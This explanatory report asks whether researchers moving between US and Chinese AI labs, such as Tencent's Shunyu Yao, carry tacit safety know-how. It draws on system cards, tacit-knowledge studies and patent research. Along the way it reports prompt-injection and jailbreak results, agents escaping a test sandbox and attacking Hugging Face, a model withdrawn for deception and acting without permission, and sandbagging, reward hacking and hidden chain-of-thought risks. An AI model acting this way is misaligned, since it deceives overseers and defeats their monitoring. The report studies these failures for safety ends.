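# Whether researchers who move between US and Chinese AI laboratories carry safety know-how with them

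## The question and the people it concerns

Some AI researchers leave American companies for Chinese ones, and others move the opposite way. They take what they know about building models with them. Part of this may be safety know-how, the practical knowledge, written or tacit, needed to find, prevent and manage dangerous behaviour or misuse of an AI model. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not put, or cannot put, into written instructions sufficient for someone else to do the same. A Chinese company can read whatever an American company publishes, but tacit knowledge has to spread some other way, and the obvious possibility is that people carry it when they change employers.

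Shunyu Yao left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2025 for Tencent, the Shenzhen company that owns the messaging service WeChat. He had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at Princeton before joining OpenAI in 2024, according to Yu (2026). At OpenAI he worked on agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, such as filling in a web form. On 17 December 2025 Tencent named him chief AI scientist and head of its departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, as Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reported. In July 2026 Tencent put its language models and its multimodal models, which also handle other kinds of data such as images, into one department under him, according to TechNode (2026).

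He could have taken safety knowledge to Tencent that OpenAI had not published. One of the products he worked on at OpenAI was Operator, an agent that uses a web browser as a person does. Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model, describing their tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is fairly detailed. It describes a monitor that watches the agent's screen and pauses the agent when a web page seems to contain planted instructions. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. An engineer at Tencent can read that, but not what the team changed that day or which fixes it tried first and dropped.

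The card acknowledges 39 people for contributing to it, including Shunyu Yao, but doesn't list their roles, so Yao may or may not have known either.

This case is easy to get wrong because another researcher has the same name. The other Shunyu Yao is a physicist who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from October 2024 to September 2025 and then joined Google DeepMind. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) states that he is not Tencent's Yao. He attracted attention because he left Anthropic partly over its executives' public statements about China, as Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. But he went to Google, so he did not leave an American company for a Chinese one. He was still at Anthropic in January 2025, when OpenAI published the Operator card, which helps to settle which Yao appears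 on it. Some reports call the Tencent scientist Vinces Yao, which makes it easier to tell the two apart.

### What a frontier laboratory does

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains general-purpose models that perform at or near the current best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such laboratories in the United States. A model gets most of its general ability from a first, very large training run. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses.

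OpenAI built Operator by training an existing model, GPT-4o, on human demonstrations of computer tasks and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Safety training happens at the same stage. For its web-research agent, OpenAI reused safety datasets from an earlier model and wrote new ones specific to browsing, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card mentions those datasets in one sentence and does not reproduce them.

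Post-training also makes models more capable. In November 2026, Tencent's model team said that its newest model, Hy4, still had much room to improve, especially in post-training, and that the team was investing heavily in reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. A specialist hired for that work brings capability know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make a model more capable, whether or not it is safe. That specialist may know a lot or very little about training models to refuse requests.

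The rest of safety work is mostly testing and deciding. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer finds weaknesses before others do. OpenAI first had its own staff attack a version of Operator with no safeguards. It then added some and invited outside testers from twenty countries to try to get around them. Testers of the web-research agent got past some of its refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

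Dangerous-capability tests measure how much serious harm a model could help with if someone wanted it to. OpenAI tested whether Operator could automate steps in biological design work, and it succeeded on 1% of the tasks. In one task, the agent reached the right page of a gene database in all ten attempts but failed every time because it misread or miscounted the letters on the screen. OpenAI rated the risk low, which seems fair for that model, but a later model that reads the screen more accurately could overcome this weakness without learning any biology. Testers therefore have to look at why a model failed as well as how often.

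Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's rules as of February 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assigned each model a risk level from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated "high" or below. Teams also make smaller decisions, such as how cautious a model should be. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious, and on a standard test the agent avoided refusing harmless requests only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The system card reports both figures, but it is harder to find a written account of how the team decided that this was acceptable for a first release.

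### The Chinese developers, and why weights matter

Six Chinese developers come up most often in discussions of this kind:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became known abroad for strong models built on modest budgets.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen family of models.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models.
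- Tencent makes the Hunyuan models, which it now releases under the short name Hy.
- Zhipu, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and trades abroad as Z.ai.

Whether all six count as frontier laboratories depends on how close a laboratory must be to the best. Tencent's own comparison put Hy4 ahead of recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and roughly level with one from Moonshot. Tencent also conceded that Hy4 trails the leading closed systems in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks, as The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reported.

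Hy4 is an open-weight model, which means Tencent has published its trained parameters (the "weights") and anyone can run or alter it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish weights too. Abdullahi points out in *Tencent Launches Hy4 AI Model With Vision and Computer-Use Capabilities* that a business can use such a model to automate office work without sending images of its screens to somebody else's servers.

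Open weights also make it harder to correct a mistake that another developer has already learned to avoid. Companies tend to turn their own models' failures into tests. OpenAI tested its web-research agent on the hardest examples that red-teamers had found against o3-mini, another of its models, and tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of it. A rival without those tests may repeat the failures. If its model is closed, it can fix the problem for every user, because they all reach the model through its servers. If it has published the weights, copies sit on other people's machines, so it can release a better version but cannot recall the old one.

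OpenAI's agent Operator shows how much this can matter. Its 31 test scenarios all involved prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, 47% with a warning in its written instructions, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI's reviewers judged that only one of the remaining cases was truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. But the monitor is separate from the agent, as is the list of blocked websites described in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). OpenAI could add newly discovered attacks to the monitor within hours.

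Hy4 can operate a computer too, and anyone can download it. Tencent could publish a monitor alongside the weights but could not make users turn it on. Only the safeguards trained into the model come with every copy, and a user with enough skill can train those away. A developer of open-weight models therefore has to get more right before release, so lessons from other developers' failures ought to be more useful to it. This is not evidence that Hy4 has the weakness Operator had.

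For well-known attacks, a team can probably learn enough by reading. Prompt injection, for example, is public knowledge, and a competent team would learn of it from OpenAI's system card or from its own first week of testing. The argument that researchers' moves matter therefore depends on what is less well known, including the judgement about which results to worry about.

### Four conditions

For a researcher's move to transmit safety know-how, four things must all be true:

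1. The person held it.
2. The person moved.
3. The person was free to use it.
4. The new employer took it up.

Failure of any one breaks the route. The same conditions apply to someone who leaves a Chinese company for an American one.

Yao clearly meets one of the conditions, since he moved. Others cannot move, and some governments use exit controls, which are rules or orders that require permission to leave a country or forbid leaving it.

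Whether he had safety know-how is less clear. His name on the Operator card suggests he did, as does the report in Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* that he led the development of agents at OpenAI. Someone in that position would have found it hard to avoid the product's safety work. But on the web page he kept while at OpenAI, Yao (2024) describes his field as "I study agents", and the ten papers he selected for it are about what agents can do and how to measure it. He probably knew about the safety work from being close to it, without doing it himself.

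Almost nothing is known about how free Yao was to use what he knew. Researchers commonly owe a former employer confidentiality, and that duty covers safety methods just as it covers other trade secrets. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* noted that neither OpenAI nor Yao had commented on the move.

Uptake depends on the new employer's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. Yao's rank helps because he runs the department that builds the models. He has also spoken publicly about safety, warning at a Hong Kong conference in November 2026 that AI models' biological abilities would soon be great enough to do harm, and saying that companies releasing open models must take safety seriously. *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, carried those remarks and added that Tencent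 had removed material on exploiting software flaws from Hy4's training data and placed the model's biological abilities well below its own threshold for high risk.

That threshold may reflect OpenAI's habits, but OpenAI has described its risk levels in public documents, and Tencent's staff could have borrowed the idea from those or arrived at it themselves. When a safety practice appears after a hire, the timing is weak evidence that the hire brought it. Stronger evidence would be a practice that nobody outside the old employer could have read about, or an account from someone who saw the hire introduce the practice.

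This report distinguishes returnees from carriers. A returnee is a Chinese-born researcher who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in China, though datasets define the term differently. A carrier is a researcher who had safety know-how at the old employer and is in a position to use it at the new one. Yao is a returnee in a position to use such know-how, but whether he is a carrier depends on how much of it he had. A student who comes home straight from an American doctorate is also a returnee, but may never have worked in a frontier laboratory.

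Because all four conditions must hold together, the researchers who transmit safety know-how may be far fewer than those who move. If, for illustration, every researcher in a group had moved and each of the other three conditions independently held for half of them, only one in eight would transmit anything. In practice the conditions are unlikely to be independent. The people who know most about a laboratory's safety work may also be bound by its strictest secrecy rules, which would make the share lower. Seniority could raise it, since a new employer is more likely to act on what a department head says than on a junior engineer's advice.

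## What safety teams know that their papers leave out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. He later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and Polanyi thought that scientists depend on similar skills. According to Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins has complained that Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. Collins preferred to watch physicists at work and note what one laboratory had failed to tell another.

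Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, looked at how scientists pass on tacit knowledge by personal contact. His case was a measurement that for about twenty years only a Moscow laboratory could make. He distinguishes five kinds of knowledge by the reason that writing fails to convey them. The AI examples below are not his:

1. Concealed knowledge. The holder wants to keep a trick back, or a journal has no room for it. In one British government test, a model that checked records of another model's actions missed 19% of the violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records compared nor a reason for the decline, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) pointed out. Somebody presumably has the number. The reason may be something nobody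 knows yet.
2. Mismatched salience. A hard experiment has countless variables, and writer and reader attend to different ones. The writer leaves out what the reader needs, and the reader does not know to ask. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). One lesson was that a test should run for as long as the real work does. A rival copying the older tests might have asked which tasks they contained and never asked how long the agent kept going.
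3. Ostensive knowledge. Someone has to point at the thing or demonstrate it. Models increasingly notice when a test is artificial, because a tool's reply is inconsistent or an obstacle looks planted, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. An experienced tester could point at the line in a fake email that gives the game away. A general instruction to make tests realistic is much less help.
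4. Unrecognised knowledge. The holder does something that matters without realising that it matters. OpenAI found that models prone to second-guessing their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised its researchers. Part of the explanation seems to be what a model thinks a test is testing. A test-writer who had always avoided giving such hints would have been passing on a good habit without knowing it.
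5. Uncognised knowledge. People form sentences in their native language without knowing how, and others pick up such abilities only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. A native speaker can often tell a threat from a joke about violence, which is a large part of judging whether a model should have refused.

Collins found that the last kind played no part in the sapphire case, because both laboratories already shared a broad language of science. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco share one too. But judging what a user means depends on everyday language, and a feel for English slang is not much use for a model whose users write in Chinese. Some safety know-how may therefore be less useful after a move, even when the researcher is free to use it.

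### What developers publish and what they keep

OpenAI has been fairly open about the aims of its post-training. It publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and on 28 September 2026 it added guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of doing something is acceptable. The guidelines recommend that both people and AI agents review training data. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also recommend tuning graders, the programs that score a model's attempts during training, to penalise "reward hacking", which means earning reward through an unintended shortcut.

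A team that follows this advice still has to work out how to tune a grader. If the penalty is too weak, the model learns the shortcut, and if the grader penalises the wrong signs, the model may learn to hide them. Labelling guidelines, which tell people or models how to judge answers, pose a similar problem. For example, a rule against helping poisoners does not settle how to respond to a nurse who asks which doses are fatal. A company can settle this with a few hundred marked examples. Those examples are written down even if the company never publishes them, but the labellers' arguments over the difficult ones may exist only in their memories.

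In red-teaming, what to test is largely public. OpenAI checks whether agents get round explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the general method for testing containment, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents from which they should be isolated.

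Methods for drawing out a model's full ability are harder to write down. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model cannot do the task, that the tester gave it poor tools, or that it deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's revision of its rules for severe risks, lists sandbagging among the areas for which the company was still developing tests. Testers need to recognize when a score is too low to believe, and they probably learn this by watching similar models improve with more help.

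Published results would be more useful if they recorded failed attempts. Collins observed that physicists leave out how hard an experiment was because the conventions of their journals make difficulty look like weakness. He suggested that they report how many runs the first success took and how many a success still takes. An AI developer could do the same for a capability test. Anyone repeating the test would then at least know when it was too early to give up.

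Misuse classifiers are programs that flag harmful requests or outputs. Developers use similar programs to monitor their own agents, and OpenAI extended these after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a likely violation crosses a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. These details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

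None of those figures is the threshold, the score at which a classifier raises an alert. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and that a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations. In ten million conversations it would catch 99 of the 100 attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many reviewers the company has and what happens to a user whose conversation sets off an alert. A company mostly learns how common misuse is from its own traffic. A researcher who moved and remembered a former employer's threshold would have a number fitted to that company's users, so knowing how to find a new threshold would be more useful.

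Organisational practice looks easy to copy. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior people review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto it. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run answer for safety in their performance reviews, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported all of this in Chinese on 29 September, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, so managers in China could read about it almost as soon as managers in California.

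It is less clear how anyone learns when to use a veto. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to press reports discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Another company would not be able to work out from those two reasons how much deception to accept in its own model.

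A company also has to decide what counts as a near-miss. Mowshowitz would count any attempt by a model to misbehave, even one that the safeguards stopped, and he did not see this in OpenAI's guidelines. A company that counts only completed harm will have fewer incidents to learn from. The count also depends on whether staff report what they see, which may depend on what happened to the last person who did.

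### Keeping a model's reasoning from its graders

One of OpenAI's September guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Developers read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as a model writing that it is going to cheat. If a grader lowers scores for such remarks, the model may learn to leave them out and keep cheating, and developers would lose that warning.

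The advice not to grade a model's chain of thought (CoT) during training takes a minute to understand, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it by accident. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to grading in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the company's second such incident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the research organisation Redwood Research, blames the company's processes. OpenAI's mistake affected several models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader at fault scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

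To avoid this, a team has to know which graders receive the model's reasoning. A large training run may use many graders written by different people, and each grader reads whatever the surrounding code passes to it. An engineer who wants a grader to check which tools a model used might give it the full record of the attempt, including the reasoning. A team can break the rule this way by accident and see no sign of it afterwards. OpenAI found its mistake only after building a system that detects this kind of grading and running it over past training.

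The team must then find out whether the mistake did any harm. OpenAI's researchers checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores and found no easily measured effect. They also tracked how readily a monitor could detect problems from the model's reasoning, and that score stayed fairly constant. For another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, they reran the training and saw no effect on the monitoring score.

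Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those. That would be about 15 attempts per million across the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip), and neither of OpenAI's measurements would necessarily detect it. But the run may have been so large that even a tiny fraction of it was a lot of training. The reviewer guessed that it used ten trillion tokens, in which case a 1% effect on the affected attempts could involve as many as 1.5 billion tokens.

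OpenAI also tested how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. The results were reassuring for the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model's habit of occasionally admitting to bad intentions might disappear at a different rate, and the reviewer wanted experiments that measured this directly.

Following the rule perfectly may not be enough. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding a model only for its final answers can also change how it reasons. The reviewer thought either effect might well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A team therefore also has to know which earlier models produced its training data, and OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track this.

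A new employer can learn the rule itself from a newspaper, but someone who had worked on one of these investigations would also know to ask which graders read which material and how anyone had checked.

### Tacit knowledge and secrets

Redwood's reviewer thought the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account was the scale of its reinforcement learning, which OpenAI left out because it was commercially sensitive. Its researchers knew the figure and could have stated it in one sentence, so this was secret information rather than a skill. OpenAI's staff filled other gaps when the reviewer asked about them, adding answers to all of his most important questions. They had probably not realized that readers would need this information until someone who knew what to ask requested it.

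Collins treats secrets as one kind of tacit knowledge, since a visit to the laboratory reveals them, though he finds them philosophically dull. This report separates them from other tacit knowledge because a secret can travel without a person. If a competent outsider were given a company's entire internal archive, anything they could then do for the first time would have depended on secrets, while anything that still required help from the staff would be tacit in the stricter sense. The two also differ legally, because a former employer can sue more easily over a copied threshold than over good judgement.

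OpenAI has begun something close to that experiment. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers and engineers who did the work. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The conversations may convey knowledge that the documents can't, or they may only save time or bring out plain facts that nobody had bothered to record. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so outsiders may never find out which is the case.

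### How tacit knowledge gets written down

A difficult procedure that depends on tacit knowledge can become routine in several ways, according to Collins. Scientists may come to understand what they were doing and write it down, the skill may spread through personal contact while still unspoken, or someone may build equipment that does the hard part. OpenAI's detector for accidental grading is such equipment. A company that had it would depend less on its engineers remembering to check.

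A Chinese team wrote down some of this knowledge in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI had published the method, but other teams often found that training became unstable, and the details that made it work were hard to find in print. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the components of the main algorithm. They concluded that the key was to limit how far the model could drift during training. They also found that a rising score from the second model was a poor sign that training was going well, and that measures such as the length of the answers and the main model's distance from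 its starting point were better indicators. They published their code with the paper.

So a capable team in China did not need to hire someone from OpenAI to learn this, and once that team had published, nobody else needed to either. The team did know from the start that the method worked, which helps. A physicist told Collins that a certain laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work.

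Unstable training is also easy to notice, because the model's answers get visibly worse, and the team can then try something else. Accidentally grading the chain of thought gives no such signal and may even make the model's reasoning look better, so I can't infer from Fudan's success that safety know-how is equally easy to recover.

Skills whose failures are silent should be harder to rediscover, and for those an experienced colleague is worth more.

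### Whether firms lack the knowledge or the will

Perhaps most safety practice is already written down, and firms that neglect it lack the will to follow it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, called such frameworks standard practice among frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) has also published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

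OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident partly supports this view. It isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and cut back standing privileges. These are ordinary computer security measures that were already known, but Help Net Security reported that they brought significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that a committee of OpenAI's non-profit board supposedly already had formal authority to halt releases, and that the trouble had begun two months before OpenAI disclosed it.

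The long-running model better supports the other side. OpenAI had tests and was willing to pause access, but its tests did not cover the failures that occurred. It then built new tests from those failures and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. More willpower beforehand would not have given OpenAI those examples. Buhl and colleagues also warn that frameworks are hard to write when the risks are new and change quickly, which is why they want safety cases to turn plans into action.

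A firm that lacks the will to follow safety practices will probably skip expensive ones even when good instructions exist, and adopt cheap ones. A firm that lacks the knowledge will probably manage well-documented practices, including some expensive ones, but do badly at those that need judgement. If a firm's practices improve after a new law or a scandal without a change of staff, the staff probably already knew what to do.

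If a firm's safety work improves after it hires an experienced specialist, the cause could be the specialist's know-how or the firm's own commitment, because a firm that recruits a safety specialist has probably just decided to take safety more seriously. There would be stronger evidence for know-how if a team with money and authority had tried for months, failed, and then succeeded once the newcomer showed it what to change. An inspector could ask a firm whether it forbids graders to see a model's chain of thought, and then ask for a list of the graders that do see it. A firm with no rule may not care, but a firm that has the rule and cannot produce the list needs somebody who knows how to make it.

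## How know-how passes between organisations when people move

If the firm finds and hires that person, its other engineers still have to learn how to make the list, or the firm will lose the skill when the newcomer leaves. Nobody seems to have tracked this process in AI safety, so the best evidence comes from physics laboratories, chipmakers and Chinese universities.

### Lasers and sapphire

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got past about half that pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built a simple version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were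 trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories involved.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how. Four involved somebody spending a long period at another laboratory, for example on a fellowship or student placement, and the other eight relied on visits and calls.

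One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins gave an example of what such builders missed. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire should be. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only the diagram stood it on the bench because it was heavy. The longer wire stopped the laser from working.

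Contact could also pass on needless precautions. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match them very accurately. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A researcher who moves between AI companies could likewise bring a laborious testing habit that does nothing, and the new employer might find it hard to tell that it was useless.

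Laboratories twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and they failed both times. Collins concluded that a go-between could pass on the skill only if they had it themselves. That conclusion matters for someone like Shunyu Yao, who led work on agents at OpenAI but may have known its safety work mainly from working near the people who did it. Someone who has only attended meetings about red-teaming can describe what the team did, but probably can't show a new team how to do it.

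Seven laboratories is a small group, and Collins admitted that the case suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so few of the physicists had learned the necessary skills as students, and much of the skill lay in equipment that he could see. He also did not rule out that a written account could be enough. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American laboratory that tried to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the measurements. AI safety is also new, but much of its equipment is code, which another team can copy exactly if it has access. Failures to reproduce work should therefore come less from details such as the length of a wire and more from choices about what to run and which results to believe.

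The sapphire case is closer to that kind of judgement. Physicists set a crystal vibrating, measured how slowly the vibration died away, and expressed the result as a "quality factor". The Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside the group had measured more than about 50 million in sapphire.

In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The visitor left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they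 measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill no longer depended on the visitor.

According to Collins, the team felt that the main thing it had learned was patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same value, they had been inclined to accept it. The Moscow physicist would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result. He also showed them where to save time. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, and he halved that, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. A good tester of AI models might teach the same two things. A low score on a dangerous-capability test deserves more attempts before anyone believes it, and a team can make more attempts if it knows where it can save time.

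Trust mattered as much as technique in Glasgow, because without it the team would have had good reason to give up. An AI safety specialist may need even more trust, because the Glasgow physicists eventually got a number that proved their visitor right, while a specialist who persuades a company to test for another month may be able to point only to the absence of harm.

In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Moscow result independently, so visits were not the only possible route. Collins attributed only part of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists also knew little about Russian science, and some suspected that the Russians had better crystals.

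### Engineers who changed employers

Case studies can show how a skill passes between people, but not how often a hire brings useful knowledge. Economists have tried to measure that with patents. A patent lists related earlier patents, so a citation is a rough sign that an inventor knew about someone else's work and built on it.

In 1999, Almeida and Kogut used such citations to study important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley. Engineers there often changed employers but seldom left the region, which fits the idea that knowledge follows people from job to job. But a region with a busy job market also tends to have shared suppliers and a lot of gossip, which could spread knowledge even if nobody changed jobs.

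Engineers who move abroad are a better test of whether know-how moves with people, because they leave behind the informal talk among local engineers. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, searched semiconductor patents for inventors who had first patented in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after checking for errors. These 28 engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards.

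A chip engineer might cite an American company's patents simply because that company dominates the field. To account for this, the study paired each patent that the engineers cited after moving with a similar patent of about the same date that they did not cite, and compared how often each kind belonged to the engineer's old employer. If, hypothetically, the old employer owned 10% of the cited patents but only 2% of the comparison patents, its size could not explain the difference. The study concluded that the engineers did build on their old employers' knowledge after they moved.

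According to Song and colleagues, Korea and Taiwan received no American semiconductor patents in 1983, but in 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with 155 for Germany. Interviews in the two countries suggested that returning engineers had played a large part in this growth. The 28 people in the sample can't account for it by themselves, and some firms learned through branches they had opened in the United States. The sample also leaves out anyone who moved and never patented again. An engineer's citation of a former employer's patent shows that the engineer remembered something useful, but not that colleagues at the new firm learned it.

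Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, then asked when a new employer learns most. They followed engineers who left American firms for firms abroad, and they found more transfer under three conditions:

- The hiring firm was less tied to building on its own earlier inventions.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
- The engineer worked outside the firm's main technical fields.

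A likely explanation is that newcomers end up working like everyone else in an established department, but can set the habits of a whole team when it has no expert for them to defer to.

These conditions are compatible with the idea of absorptive capacity, although the two seem to conflict. Cohen and Levinthal, who made the term well known in 1990, argued that a firm's ability to take in outside knowledge depends on what it already knows. A firm with no chip engineers would not know which one to hire, and would not understand the advice it got. Song and colleagues write that, paradoxically, the firms best placed to catch up are those that already have some experience. The firm needs enough background to understand the newcomer, but few settled habits in the newcomer's own speciality. Hiring can also build absorptive capacity, because an experienced engineer helps the firm judge outside knowledge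 it meets later.

Chinese AI developers look well placed by this standard. Anyone who has trained a model with reinforcement learning knows what a grader is, and could follow a newcomer's explanation of why some graders should not be given a model's reasoning. If a company has few safety staff, the newcomer's expertise will also be distant from what it knows and outside its main work. On the patent evidence alone, a safety specialist might therefore teach such a company more than another specialist in making models more capable.

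However, Palomeras (2010) argued that inventors whose knowledge another employer could use are worth more on the job market, and so are more likely to leave. The engineers in studies like these were probably people whose knowledge another employer wanted, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a company hires a safety specialist for other work.

The size of the hiring firm may also matter. Palomeras cites an earlier finding that start-ups learned from their hires less effectively as they grew. If that also holds for AI, one experienced hire would change more at a small firm like Moonshot than at a large one like Tencent, unless the large firm gave that person unusual authority, as Tencent gave Yao.

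### Scientists who returned to China

The largest study of returnees to China concerns academic science. Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou examined more than 600,000 papers that 1.2 million scholars published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026). They counted as a returnee any ethnically Chinese scientist whose stated affiliation changed from an institution abroad to one in China, inferring ethnicity from names. This definition would miss a student who came home before publishing in one of these journals, and it would include some people who weren't returning, such as a Singaporean with a Chinese name who took a job in Shanghai. By this definition, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

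Each scientist's score was based on citations, adjusted for co-authorship and relative to others who published in the same year. A local scientist's score rose by about 8% in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee, and was about 15% higher three years later.

This could mean that good scientists find each other, or that any foreign connection helps, whether or not it comes through someone who returned to China. To address the second possibility, the paper looks only at scientists who already had co-authors outside China before they first worked with a returnee. These scientists already had whatever benefit foreign collaboration brings, so a further rise ought to reflect something particular to the returnee.

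The first possibility is harder to exclude, because a returnee may choose a partner whose work is about to take off, and citations from earlier years wouldn't show that. The result held up under several statistical methods. The gain also lasted for years, which is reassuring because one well-cited joint paper might raise a score only briefly. But nobody assigned returnees to collaborators at random, so the 15% estimate may be too high.

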